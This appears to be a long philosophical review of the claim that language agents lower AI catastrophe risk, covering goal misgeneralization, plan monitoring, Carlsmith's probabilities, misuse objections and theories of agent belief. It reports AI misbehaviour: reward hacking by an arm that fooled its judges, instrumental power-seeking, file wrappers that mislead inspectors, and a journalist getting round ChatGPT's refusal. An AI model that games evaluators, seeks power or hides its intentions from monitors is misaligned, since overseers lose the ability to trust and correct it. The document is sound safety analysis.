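With a language agent, a developer would write "Try to win the race" and leave the planning to the underlying model. The model's training text contains plenty about races, and an agent with this goal would have no reason to circle in a lagoon. Developers can add limits the same way, with a sentence such as "Do not harm humans". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that giving goals in words effectively eliminates the worry about reward misspecification.

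That is too strong, because a written goal can also leave out something its author cares about. "Try to win the race" doesn't mention ramming the other boats, so whether the agent rams them depends on whether the model fills in the missing condition as the author would have. Cyber Magazine (2026) quotes security executives who wrote a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They warn that an agent with an underspecified goal and too much authority could attack critical infrastructure just to complete its task, without any malicious intent. This general warning doesn't measure how often that happens, but it applies to goals in words as much as to goals in numbers.

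Rewards also shape language agents through the underlying model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and the training rewards what they approve of. One agent trained this way to grasp a ball learned instead to hover its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. Language models trained this way tend to answer differently depending on what they expect their users to think. A developer with a new goal no longer has to design a reward for it, which avoids mistakes like the lagoon. But any faults from the model's training carry over to every agent that runs on it.

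LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robustly aligning an AI system's values with those of humanity. If so, nobody could robustly align a system that people can steer only by numerical rewards, and language agents would have an advantage that no improvement in reward design could match. Linguistic communication may still be far from sufficient, so the argument supports choosing language agents over the alternatives more than it supports any particular estimate of how safe they are.

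### When circumstances change

Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal. The agent that went on hoarding keys had trained where keys were scarce. Nearly every key it picked up helped it open a chest, so rewarding it for opening chests also rewarded it for collecting keys. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this will happen often, because whatever reliably leads to a goal also reliably comes before the reward, so training tends to produce agents that want the means for their own sake.

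That matters for AGI because some means help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that a capable agent would have reason to acquire power whatever it ultimately wanted, an idea known as instrumental convergence. On their account, the agent wants power only as a means to its goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that an agent that cannot tell means from ends might come to want power for its own sake, and would then have no reason to stop once it had enough for its original goals.

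Agents can also learn the wrong goal when two features always occur together in training. Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to go for the gem. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, and researchers could only find out by running the test. In another maze, researchers put cheese in the upper right corner, and agents learned to go to the corner. They still did this to some extent when researchers sometimes moved the cheese during training, so a more varied environment doesn't always fix the problem.

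A developer can tell a language agent whether to look for colour or shape. If an agent's goal is to open chests and it has the information that keys open them, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect it to collect only as many keys as it needs, because models like GPT-4 can easily work out that spare keys don't open anything. They give no experimental evidence for this. It is a plausible prediction about easy cases, and most of their examples are easy cases.

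In harder cases, the developer would have to foresee which distinction will matter and mention it. Otherwise, the agent's behaviour again depends on habits the underlying model picked up in training. Those habits come from human writing, so they are probably closer to what the developer meant than a maze agent's preference for yellow. But language models can also learn the wrong rule. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but which also explained how to steal without getting caught. It seemed to have learned to be helpful whether or not the answer was harmful. An instruction such as "Do not harm humans" only works if the model has learned the right rule about harm.

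### The submersible on the seabed

An agent may also face a situation for which human writing offers no guidance. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted an earlier version of their paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader asked what would happen once the world had changed so much that the language model lacked concepts it needed. The reader thought language agents would be too slow to compete if people first had to invent the concepts, use them for a while and retrain the model.

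In the journal version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to a similar worry from a referee with a thought experiment. A language agent that can process images as well as text controls a submersible to mine minerals from the seabed, and is too isolated to contact anyone. It then meets an unknown form of life that behaves in complex and intelligent ways and that the mining harms. The question is whether the agent would stop mining.

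Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent could at least reason about what it had found. Software such as Meta's Segment Anything can pick out objects of any kind in an image, and the agent could refer to the creatures as "new lifeform" without having a name for them. They accept that there is a real danger it would keep mining, and that this could be called goal misgeneralization. They reply that a human in charge of the submersible might keep mining too, and that a language agent could be safer than a human because its programmers could add automatic checks on its behaviour. They add that even if the agent behaved badly, its behaviour would probably still be interpretable, because it would write down its reasons.

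Comparing the agent with a human operator sets a low standard. A human who misjudges the situation damages one stretch of seabed and can be replaced, whereas the systems that worry Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini might do harm on a scale that nobody could reverse. Their case is stronger when the comparison is with a reward-trained agent, which would keep mining and leave no explanation. But nobody could read the language agent's written reasons until the submersible was recovered, and an automatic check on board would face the same unfamiliar situation as the agent. The check could not enforce a rule to stop when mining harms living things if it did not recognise the creatures as alive.

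### Reading the plan before the agent acts

Employers accused of discrimination and police officers accused of misusing force have to explain what they did and why. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see asking for reasons in this way as one of the main tools societies have for keeping dangerous behaviour in check. They give Gato, a single neural network trained to perform well across text, images and games, as an example of a system on which the tool does not work. Gato has no stored sentence that records what it is trying to do, and nothing like reasoning from beliefs and desires. To find out why it took an action, someone would have to make sense of the network itself, and often nobody can.

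Such systems may also do things that no person would think of. On move 37 of a game against one of the world's best Go players, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a play that live commentators took for a mistake but that proved pivotal to its win. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that in a conflict between AI and humans, people would have trouble preparing for strategies they could not imagine.

With a language agent, the equivalent of the commentators could read the plan in advance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may do little to help researchers understand the neural networks that write the plans. But they argue that human neurons are hardly easier to read, and people still understand one another's reasons well enough to predict what they will do. They also propose asking GPT-4 to list the pros and cons of an agent's plan, and expect the plan to change with circumstances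 in the ways the list implies. For example, if GPT-4 lists "the café is free on the 14th" as a pro of a party plan, the agent should choose another date if the café is booked that day. This is a good test, but they do not run it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an AI system less capable than an AGI, rather than a person, could look for plans that involve seeking power. A model like GPT-4 could grade each plan for how dangerous it is, and the scaffold could block the agent whenever a plan failed. They propose this grading partly as a safeguard against an advanced model that has goals of its own. The scaffold could also run ten copies of the underlying model and act only if all ten recommend the same plan.

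All of this depends on the dangerous part of a plan being in the text. Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a company writes "Get the supplier to agree to a lower price". A grader would pass that step. If the agent then threatens to leak the supplier's customer records, the threat first appears in the message itself, so the grader also has to read outgoing messages, and quickly. The reader on the Alignment Forum asked how much of a human's real beliefs and desires text can capture, since people also plan with whatever their synapses encode. Similarly, some of what guides a language agent's planning is only in the weights of its underlying model.

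### Why developers might choose language agents

Readable goals and plans would lower the risk only if developers built AGI from language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents could in principle reach AGI, because many people think that language models are a path to it, and a language agent is a language model with extra machinery. They think language agents still lack suitable ways of acting on the world, enough memory to hold and update long-term plans, and underlying models that reason well enough.

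They also think language agents are likely to win out commercially. They argue that scaffolds make language models better at planning, so language agents are more capable than rival designs, and that customers can use them by talking to them. They add that governments, companies and consumers prefer systems that can explain themselves, and that the safety benefits will attract investment. Their evidence on capability was Voyager's success at tasks in Minecraft, which is weak support for a claim about how people will build AGI. They acknowledge that language agents may struggle with tasks that take know-how or trial and error, and that investment will go to reinforcement learning if it does better there. As a compromise, they suggest an agent that reasons in language and uses separate modules, trained with rewards, for narrow skills.

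They are more cautious in their advice to researchers than in their forecast. They accept that it may be safer to build only systems that answer questions, rather than agents, though they worry that goal-directed behaviour might emerge in those systems too. They recommend that anyone who does invest in agents should invest in language agents.

### The calculation

To estimate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He broke the danger from power-seeking AI into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true. The product of the six is the probability of catastrophe. His opening claims are that building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable by 2070, and that people will have strong incentives to do it. Since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask about the risk if AGI exists,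 they use only the other four:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.099$$

or about 10%. The numbers stand, in order, for the probability that building AGI unlikely to seek power is much more difficult than building AGI that performs similarly without that safeguard, that some AGI systems will then meet inputs that cause them to seek power, that this will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

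Carlsmith's own total in 2021 was about 5%, because it included the chance that nobody would build such systems by 2070. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used the 2021 figures in their 2023 paper. The two claims they leave out must together have had a probability of about a half, since including them halves the total. If that probability had stayed the same, the revised risk given AGI would be around 20% or more, twice their starting point. Using the revised risk would double all their results but not change the proportional reductions.

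Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's summary also changes Carlsmith's claims slightly. As worded in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), his claims concern "APS" systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware), and the difficult task is to build one that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it would meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require only an acceptably low probability of power-seeking, which is easier to achieve, so Carlsmith's 0.4 is probably a little high for their version.

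They judge that language agents lower the probability of the difficulty claim and the disempowerment claim "very substantially", and that of the claim about inputs "moderately". These words are hard to quantify exactly, so they try two readings. On the strong reading, "very substantially" means a tenfold cut and "moderately" means a cut of one half. On the modest reading, the cuts are one half and one quarter. Each cut depends on a different claim about the stored text.

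| Carlsmith's claim | 2021 figure | Strong reading | Modest reading | What has to be true of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI unlikely to seek power is much harder to build | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | The agent acts on the written goal, and the model understands it as its author meant |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 | The model still understands the goal that way in unfamiliar situations |
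| Power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | The stored plans include the dangerous steps, and someone reads them in time to act |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Nothing |

Multiplying down the columns gives about 0.05% on the strong reading and about 1.9% on the modest one, which are reductions of about 200-fold and 5-fold from 10%. At the start of the paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents should reduce the estimate by "approximately one order of magnitude", or about tenfold, which is between these two results.

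### If part of the argument fails

Each cut rests on a separate claim, so it is easy to see how much of the result remains if one claim turns out false. The following calculations are this report's own, using Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's figures.

Suppose that written goals work as they hope, but nobody can detect dangerous plans from the text. The disempowerment factor then goes back to 0.4. The strong reading gives

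$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.005$$

and the modest one, with 0.2 and 0.49 in place of 0.04 and 0.325, gives about 0.037. Now suppose the opposite, that written goals make AGI no easier to align but people can still read its plans and intervene. The other factors go back to Carlsmith's values and only the disempowerment factor is lower, at 0.04 or 0.2.

| Assumption | Strong reading | Modest reading |
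|---|---|---|
| Language agents make no difference | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Written goals and readable plans both help | 0.05% (200-fold cut) | 1.9% (5-fold) |
| Only written goals help | 0.5% (20-fold) | 3.7% (2.7-fold) |
| Only readable plans help | 1.0% (10-fold) | 4.9% (2-fold) |

On the strong reading, either half of the argument alone yields at least the tenfold reduction that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim. On the modest reading, readable plans alone only halve the risk. The choice between readings therefore matters about as much as whether plans are detectable, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give no reason to prefer either one.

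The table treats the parts as if they would fail separately, which is generous, because some faults would undermine all of them at once. If the stored sentences have little influence on what an agent does, writing a good goal does not align the agent, and reading its plans does not reveal that it is misaligned. The disempowerment factor also applies only to worlds where AGI has already begun to seek power. In many of those worlds something must have gone wrong with the written goals, so they are the worlds where people should trust the written plans least.

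Suppose someone is 90% confident that the text works as the strong reading needs, and thinks that otherwise the risk is the full 9.9%. The total is then

$$0.9 \times 0.05\% + 0.1 \times 9.9\% \approx 1.0\%$$

Nearly all of this comes from the 10% chance of being wrong. On the modest reading, the same doubt raises the total from 1.9% to about 2.7%. Combining the more optimistic reading with modest doubt about its foundations therefore gives a tenfold reduction, though Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't present it that way.

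Doubt about whether developers will adopt language agents has the same effect. They call adoption likely and say their revised probabilities already account for how likely it is. But if other kinds of AGI carry a 9.9% risk, even a one-in-200 chance that developers build one of those instead adds about 0.05%, which equals the entire strong estimate before counting any risk from language agents. To accept that estimate, one would have to think language agents are almost certain to prevail.

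The starting figure is no more certain. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who gives 10% to 20%, calls all such estimates a wild guess. These estimates do not all describe the same event, and they cover more than misalignment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that their claim is about the size of the reduction, whatever the starting figure. That is a fair reply to people who mostly share their premises, but someone who puts the risk at 99.99% presumably does not believe that a written goal would keep an AGI in check.

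Goldstein has since argued that alignment is difficult. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine what they call the alignment survival story, in which AI systems become extremely powerful but people survive because they have aligned the systems with human values. They object, among other things, that AI systems will form goals that conflict with those of humans. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies that they don't substantiate the claim that such systems would end up in destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's challenges apply to alignment in general rather than to language agents in particular, so they don't amount to a retraction of the 2023 argument. But they are in some tension with a probability of 0.04 that aligned AGI is much harder to build.

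### Easy to direct, easy to misuse

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) accepts that language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions. But he argues that this includes harmful intentions, so language agents also make harmful AI systems more likely. He concludes that using language agents to lower risk probably does more harm than good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cannot answer him by denying that language agents make alignment easier, because that is their own thesis.

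Yum lists many people who might misuse language agents, including armies, criminals, governments that want to control their populations, careless people, and people with false beliefs, such as a well-meaning person who builds an AI to support a political party without realising that its leaders are malicious. He does not think developers can keep such people out, because hackers steal software and screening cannot reliably tell who will stay responsible. Models refuse some requests, but users find ways around the refusals. He cites a journalist who failed to get a phishing email from ChatGPT, then easily got a convincing technical support note that urged her editor to install a system update.

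Yum has three reasons for expecting the harm to exceed the benefit. Some harms, such as those from an engineered bioweapon, would be irreversible, while no benefit is permanent. Regulators require a company to test a cancer-detection system before hospitals use it, but criminals can act without waiting for approval. And it is generally easier to cause damage than to sustain something beneficial. Yum borrows a thought experiment from Bostrom in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Humanity might not have survived that discovery, whatever the benefits of nuclear technology. Yum thinks language agents move the world closer to that situation, though he calls his reasons speculative and does not recommend giving up language agents altogether.

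Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees with Yum that malicious use is a serious danger and that reducing one risk may increase the other, but disagrees about how to compare them. An alignment strategy improves safety if it makes a safe outcome more likely, so the baseline should be a world where AI research continues at its normal pace and nobody adopts the strategy. Most of the good and bad outcomes that Yum lists, from cancer detection to surveillance, depend on advances in computer vision and language models that will happen in either world, so they should mostly cancel out. Yum also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, the one outcome the strategy is meant to prevent.

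Yum argues that misalignment matters less because the results of misaligned AI are often fairly harmless. His examples are a program that mistranslated a name and a virtual assistant that unhelpfully told people where to find cheese. By contrast, he says, an AI system whose operator wants destruction will reliably pursue it. Kirk-Giannini answers that these are the wrong examples, because people who fear a misalignment catastrophe have in mind advanced agents that do unintended things competently. He is right, since a harmless mistake by a translation program is little evidence about what an AGI would do.

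The reply shows that Yum has not established his conclusion, but it does not establish the opposite. On the modest reading of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's numbers, language agents reduce the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 9.9% to 1.9%, or by 8 percentage points. If the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, the strategy would do net harm only if it raised the risk of a malicious actor catastrophe by more than 8 points, which would be a very large increase. But if the risk of misalignment is only 1% without the strategy, the strategy can lower it by at most 1 point, and a much smaller rise in misuse would outweigh that. Someone who thinks misalignment unlikely should therefore take Yum's objection more seriously than someone who starts from Carlsmith's figure.

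Kirk-Giannini does not answer Yum's point about interpretability. Yum imagines an organisation that wants an AI system to develop a bioweapon but hesitates in case the system makes a mistake. If the organisation can read the system's thoughts, it has less reason to hesitate. Yum adds that believing language agents are easy to direct could encourage such groups, whether or not it is true. If the stored text turns out to be a poor guide to what agents do, most of the protection against misalignment disappears, but the text could still encourage malicious users for as long as they trust it.

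## The objection that stored text does not settle what the agent believes

A person can read an agent's goals from its files only if the sentences mean roughly the same thing to the agent as to the reader. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their paper online in 2023, a commenter showed how easily a programmer could make those meanings differ.

### A task list that means its opposite

The commenter disputed the claim that an agent's architecture enforces the functional roles of its beliefs and desires. The example was BabyAGI, an early language agent that works through a queue of written tasks. If a programmer wrapped the queue in a small function that stored the opposite of each task and switched it back before passing it on, BabyAGI would work exactly as before, but its files would mislead anyone who read them. Data stored as English words therefore need not have the meaning of those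 words.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accepted the example but denied that it refutes their view. If someone gives this agent the task "Write a poem about existential risk", the file will contain "Do not write a poem about existential risk". Anyone who knows about the wrapper knows that each sentence in the file stands for an instruction to do the opposite, so the agent's plan is to write the poem. They claim that every language agent's design yields a translation function, a rule that maps its stored sentences to what they mean for that agent. In an ordinary agent the rule leaves each sentence unchanged, and in the wrapped BabyAGI it adds a "not" that cancels the one in the file.

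The reply works, but it means that reading the files is not enough. A developer who wrote the wrapper can reverse its effect, but a regulator or customer who sees only the files will get every task backwards. Even the developer cannot translate OpenAI's encrypted compaction items. A translation function presumably exists for those too, but only OpenAI has it.

### What the code leaves open

The wrapper is an easy case because it is ordinary code, and a programmer can see that it negates things. The harder step comes after the scaffold has finished. One cycle of a language agent looks like this:

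$$a = M(r(S, o))$$

Here $S$ is the stored text, $o$ is the latest observation, $r$ is the scaffold's procedure for selecting sentences and arranging them in a prompt, $M$ is the underlying model, and $a$ is the resulting action. Reading the code reveals $r$ exactly. But the functional role of a stored sentence includes its effect on $a$, which also depends on $M$.

Suppose two coding agents run on different models but have the same scaffold code, and both have the instruction "Keep the project folder tidy" in their files. One agent moves old files into an archive, and the other deletes them. A translation function recovered from the code would give the sentence the same meaning in both agents, even though it has a different role in each.

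Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that an agent's architecture includes its underlying model. Each agent would then have a translation function, but researchers would have to find it by experiment, since they could not recover it by reading the design.

A better answer is that language models learn from human writing and so tend to use English sentences much as English speakers do. Another commenter suggested this, adding that evidence about language models points to a translation function close to ordinary meaning. The critic who invented the BabyAGI wrapper offered some informal support. When the critic told GPT-4 that any key would open any chest but would work only once, it described taking just two keys. This was a quick test of what the model wrote, not of how an agent collects keys. Still, it would be strange if a system that can discuss keys this sensibly attached some private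 meaning to the word.

This answer is probably right about everyday sentences, but it means that any guarantee of what the stored text means comes from the model's training rather than the scaffold. People can check that guarantee only by looking at what the model does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agreed in the same discussion that their claims about safety need empirical testing. A model might also have learned to treat some sentences as the wrapper does, and no line of code would reveal it. Hidden goals would be a more serious version of this possibility.

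### Beliefs that are in no file

The commenter who asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture thought that a language agent would have only text to plan with. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that if the language of thought hypothesis is true, people also reach their beliefs through sentence-like symbols.

The reply does not quite answer the question. If people do think in sentence-like symbols, those symbols include everything they believe, whereas an agent's file includes only what someone or something wrote there. The commenter was also wrong about the agent, which draws on the weights of its underlying model as well as the file. John Lin, the Smallville pharmacist, may have no stored sentence saying that rain makes people wet or that customers cannot come in through a locked door, but his plans assume both.

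Under the proposal that believing something means having a sentence with that content in memory, John believes neither of these things. That is odd, because nearly everyone believes that their kitchen is smaller than France, though few people have ever had the thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could widen their proposal to include the assumptions built into the underlying model. John would then have a sensible set of beliefs, but most would be in the weights, where nobody can read them. This may not matter much for safety as long as the unwritten beliefs are common knowledge, since an inspector will make the same assumptions.

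The objection matters more when the agent's memory file conflicts with the model's weights. Suppose a customer tells John that aspirin is safe to take with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a later reflection adds the sentence "Aspirin is safe to take with warfarin" to his memory stream. This is false because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and that warning appeared many times in the underlying model's training text. Three customers then come to the counter.

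- Ana asks whether she can take the two drugs together. The scaffold retrieves the sentence, the model goes along with it, and John tells her that she can.
- Ben asks the same thing in different words. The scaffold retrieves the sentence again, but the model's reply follows its training, and John warns him not to.
- Carla wants something for her father's headache and mentions that he takes warfarin. Her question resembles John's memories of her family more than it resembles the sentence about aspirin, so the sentence stays in the file. John steers her away from aspirin.

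An inspector who had read the file would have predicted the dangerous answer each time, but would have been right only about Ana. Someone who listened at the counter would say that John contradicts himself. He may have no single belief on the matter. Elga and Rayo have defended the idea that a person's beliefs come in fragments, with different situations calling up different ones, and John fits that description rather well.

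Experiments are needed to determine how often a model follows its prompt when the prompt conflicts with its training. Correcting the sentence would protect Ana, but it would not help a customer whose file is right when the weights are wrong and the scaffold fails to retrieve the correction.

### When a notebook entry counts as a belief

Philosophers were debating whether written records can hold beliefs long before language agents existed. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another character, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook entry does for him what memory does for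 her.

Not every written record counts as a belief. Otto's entry does because he relies on the notebook whenever it is relevant, can readily get the information, and endorses what he finds there without checking it. Clark and Chalmers also considered requiring that Otto had consciously endorsed the entry earlier, but were less sure of this condition. They were writing about people, so applying their conditions to an agent's memory is only an illustration.

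| Entry | Available? | Relied on when relevant? | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum's address in Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rule in the CLAUDE.md file at the root of a project | Yes, Claude Code loads it at the start of every session | Mostly | Mostly, though Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will comply |
| A note in one of Claude Code's topic files | Yes, if the model opens the file | Only if the model opens the file | Depends on the model |
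| Omar's nut allergy in Rosa's memory stream | Only when it scores high enough | When Omar knocks, but not when Rosa plans a cake | Depends on the model |
| Aspirin and warfarin in John's memory stream | For Ana and Ben | For Ana | For Ana |

Whether an entry is available depends mostly on the scaffold, and whether the agent endorses it depends on the underlying model. So nobody can tell which entries are beliefs from the code or the file alone. By these standards, the project rule is close to being a belief and the aspirin sentence probably isn't one, which seems right.

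Otto's case also helps Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. If his notebook can hold beliefs that his brain has lost, a sceptic cannot dismiss an agent's files just because the information is missing from the network. But the notebook extends a mind Otto already had, and a sceptic can reply that a language agent has no mind to consult its files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would presumably say that the whole agent, scaffold and model together, corresponds to Otto, and that the file is its memory.

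### Goals that may not be desires

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI Research, is more sceptical about language agents' desires than about the agents themselves. The abstract of his article *The Agency in Language Agents* begins with a doubt about whether such systems are agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. The Sorbonne lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe how he resolves this doubt and where he disagrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini.

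According to the slides, Butlin counts something as an agent if its outputs may be due to its sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about its goals to change itself and so becomes more likely, over several steps, to do things that serve them. A program does not qualify if it only learns to label images, or if its useful behaviour comes entirely from what its designer knew. A chatbot trained only to predict text is a borderline case. ChatGPT qualifies with a reservation, because reinforcement learning shaped its responses to single prompts but not its conduct over whole conversations. Smallville's inhabitants qualify because their memories, reflections and explicit goals let them learn which actions are useful. Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results, easily qualifies.

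For desire Butlin asks for more. He begins with Quinn's man who is disposed to turn on radios without seeing any point in it, and concludes that a state can combine with beliefs to cause action without being a desire. He adds two conditions:

1. The agent uses the state in practical reasoning. Its way of choosing actions must be something that can succeed or fail at picking actions that serve its goals.
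2. The agent acquires and revises its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. Someone who wants to run a marathon and also to work every evening will feel the strain and eventually give something up.

The slides leave open whether the first condition is met. A language model may have learned to reason about goals while learning to predict text, or it may only have learned to write what a person with those goals would write. Smallville's agents fail the second condition because the designers set their goals, and reflection works on their memories, not their goals.

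That last point needs a little qualification. Smallville's scaffold keeps goals and memories in one list, and reflection produced the statement that Klaus is dedicated to his research, which looks a lot like a goal. Still, nothing in the process tends to make an agent's goals consistent. Isabella could store two incompatible ambitions indefinitely.

The slides also raise the question whether Butlin's conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of it in humans. There is some reason to think the second condition is only typical. A woman who wakes from an operation with a sudden longing to see the sea surely wants to see it, even though the longing didn't come from fitting her desires together.

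The condition about practical reasoning matters more for predicting behaviour. If the model only imitates, an agent whose file contains the goal of finishing a report by Friday may put the work off until Thursday night, as people with that goal often do. The file would still be informative, but an inspector would be wrong to expect the agent to pursue its goal efficiently. The condition about history is awkward for anyone who relies on the files, because reward-based training, which shapes all of a model's tendencies with common signals, is more like the process Butlin describes than typing a sentence into a file is. If language agents do have desires by his standard, those desires are most likely in the weights.

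### Whose beliefs they are

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, go further than Butlin. They hold that before anyone asks what a system believes, they must be able to distinguish it from its surroundings, recognise it as the same thing within and across sessions, and describe it without contradiction. They argue that language agents struggle to meet these conditions because of the language models inside them. These models keep no record between requests and choose their words partly at random. Small changes in the wording of their input can greatly change their output, and their only access to the world is through text.

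Stored text is supposed to make up for the missing record, but Perrier and Bennett answer that memory "is just another form of context" and leaves the model itself unchanged, so the model's output can still depart from what the record contains. They also point out that several agents may run on one model and share some of their memory, which makes the agents hard to count. A shop might run forty copies of a customer-service agent that all read and write the same folder. When one copy notes that a customer wants a refund, it isn't obvious whether the other thirty-nine now believe it, or whether there is just one believer holding forty conversations. The reverse problem arises if the shop replaces the model but keeps the folder. By the stored-sentence rule, all the beliefs stay the same, even if the new model treats "tidy" as "delete".

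Perrier and Bennett conclude that language agents have no mental states in any traditional sense, and that their apparent mental states are inferences people draw from their outputs. Followers of Davidson or Dennett can accept this, since they would say much the same about people. Perrier and Bennett's point about missing records applies to the model but not to the whole agent, whose files persist. This weakens their objection, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute beliefs to the whole agent.

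Randomness and sensitivity to wording are harder to answer, because they cast doubt on whether a stored sentence has one stable role. If an agent that has stored "Keep the project folder tidy" archives files nine times and deletes them once, the translation function has to give a probability instead of a meaning. Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people vary too. They reply that a person remains the same person however others describe her, whereas a change in the prompt can change what a language agent is. They present no measurements of how often this happens, and they accept that how much it matters is largely an empirical question. They recommend that developers measure an agent's stability before, during and after deployment. They also suspect that a model could become much more stable only by losing some of its versatility.

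Contradictions in the stored text cause similar trouble. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent. Smallville's scaffold has no such mechanism for its memory streams. It would store both "The café closes at six" and "The café closes at eight" and retrieve whichever scored higher. The model could detect the conflict only if both sentences reached the prompt. How bad this is depends on the theory of belief. Shea notes that views which attribute representations based on an agent's pattern of behaviour require them to be fairly coherent, while views which treat them as real inner states do not. A follower of Fodor could therefore say that the agent has two contradictory beliefs. A follower of Dennett, who attributes beliefs to make sense of behaviour, might be unable to say when the agent thinks the café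 closes.

### Believing something and assuming it

A stable file can still fail to show what kind of state a sentence records. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one thinks it true. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, but not rely on that claim when deciding whether to lend him her car. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay roughly the same across situations, whereas what people accept varies with what is at stake.

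Friedman and Duede criticize a different body of work, the research that looks for beliefs inside language models. Much of it uses probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to separate belief from acceptance, because accepted claims also influence what a model does, turn up across many subjects and fit together to some extent. A more basic problem is that a probe may not detect truth in general. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested one that had been trained on affirmative statements, it failed on negated ones.

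The same difficulty arises for a file, although its sentences are in English. Suppose a coding agent's instructions include "The backups run every night". The agent may treat this as a fact or as a working assumption, and the sentence would look the same either way. A tester could ask the agent to rename a file, then to erase a database. If it checks the backups only before erasing the database, it has probably been treating the sentence as an assumption. The tester could also plant a log that shows last night's backup failing. An agent that believed the sentence should change its mind on seeing the log.

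This is the kind of evidence that Friedman and Duede want researchers to put first. They call their approach ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. It involves studying what a system does across many settings that differ in evidence, stakes and surroundings, while also using tools that look inside the system. They take the idea from an argument in neuroscience that nobody can understand a brain without studying behaviour, and they apply it to desire as well. Cappelen and Dever think that language models have desires. They say anything has desires if it shows enough of eight features, including acting to get what it wants and having its attention caught by relevant information. By that standard, an agent could meet neither of Butlin's conditions and still have desires. Friedman and Duede expect that observing a model's choices will be important in testing for such features, even for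 researchers who can see everything inside it.

For safety, the disadvantage of evidence from behaviour is that it arrives after the agent has acted, when it is too late to stop the plan. A developer could check how well an agent's files predict its behaviour in many ordinary situations, then rely on the files in new ones. This is sensible, but it assumes that the files stay as reliable in situations unlike any the developer tried.

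### Attribution as a default

Each of the sceptics' examples shows an agent behaving inconsistently, or in a way that its file does not predict, which can suggest that it has no real beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that this conclusion seldom follows. They write mainly about conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which lack the scaffold and files of a Smallville resident, but much of their argument also applies to such residents.

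They propose that when something appears to have a mind, people should treat it as having one until they find a good reason not to. They quote Stevan Harnad's remark that someone who had written to a pen-pal for a lifetime would not need to see him to infer that he had a mind. If the pen-pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to change that conclusion for that reason alone. Such attributions may be wrong, but the burden of proof is on whoever wants to withdraw them.

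One way to argue that a system lacks beliefs is to show that its abilities are not robust. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on their tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure as well. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because their input arrives in chunks of several letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People also fail in systematic ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. We don't take this as evidence that people have no beliefs about the Bible, and early and smaller language models often made the same mistake.

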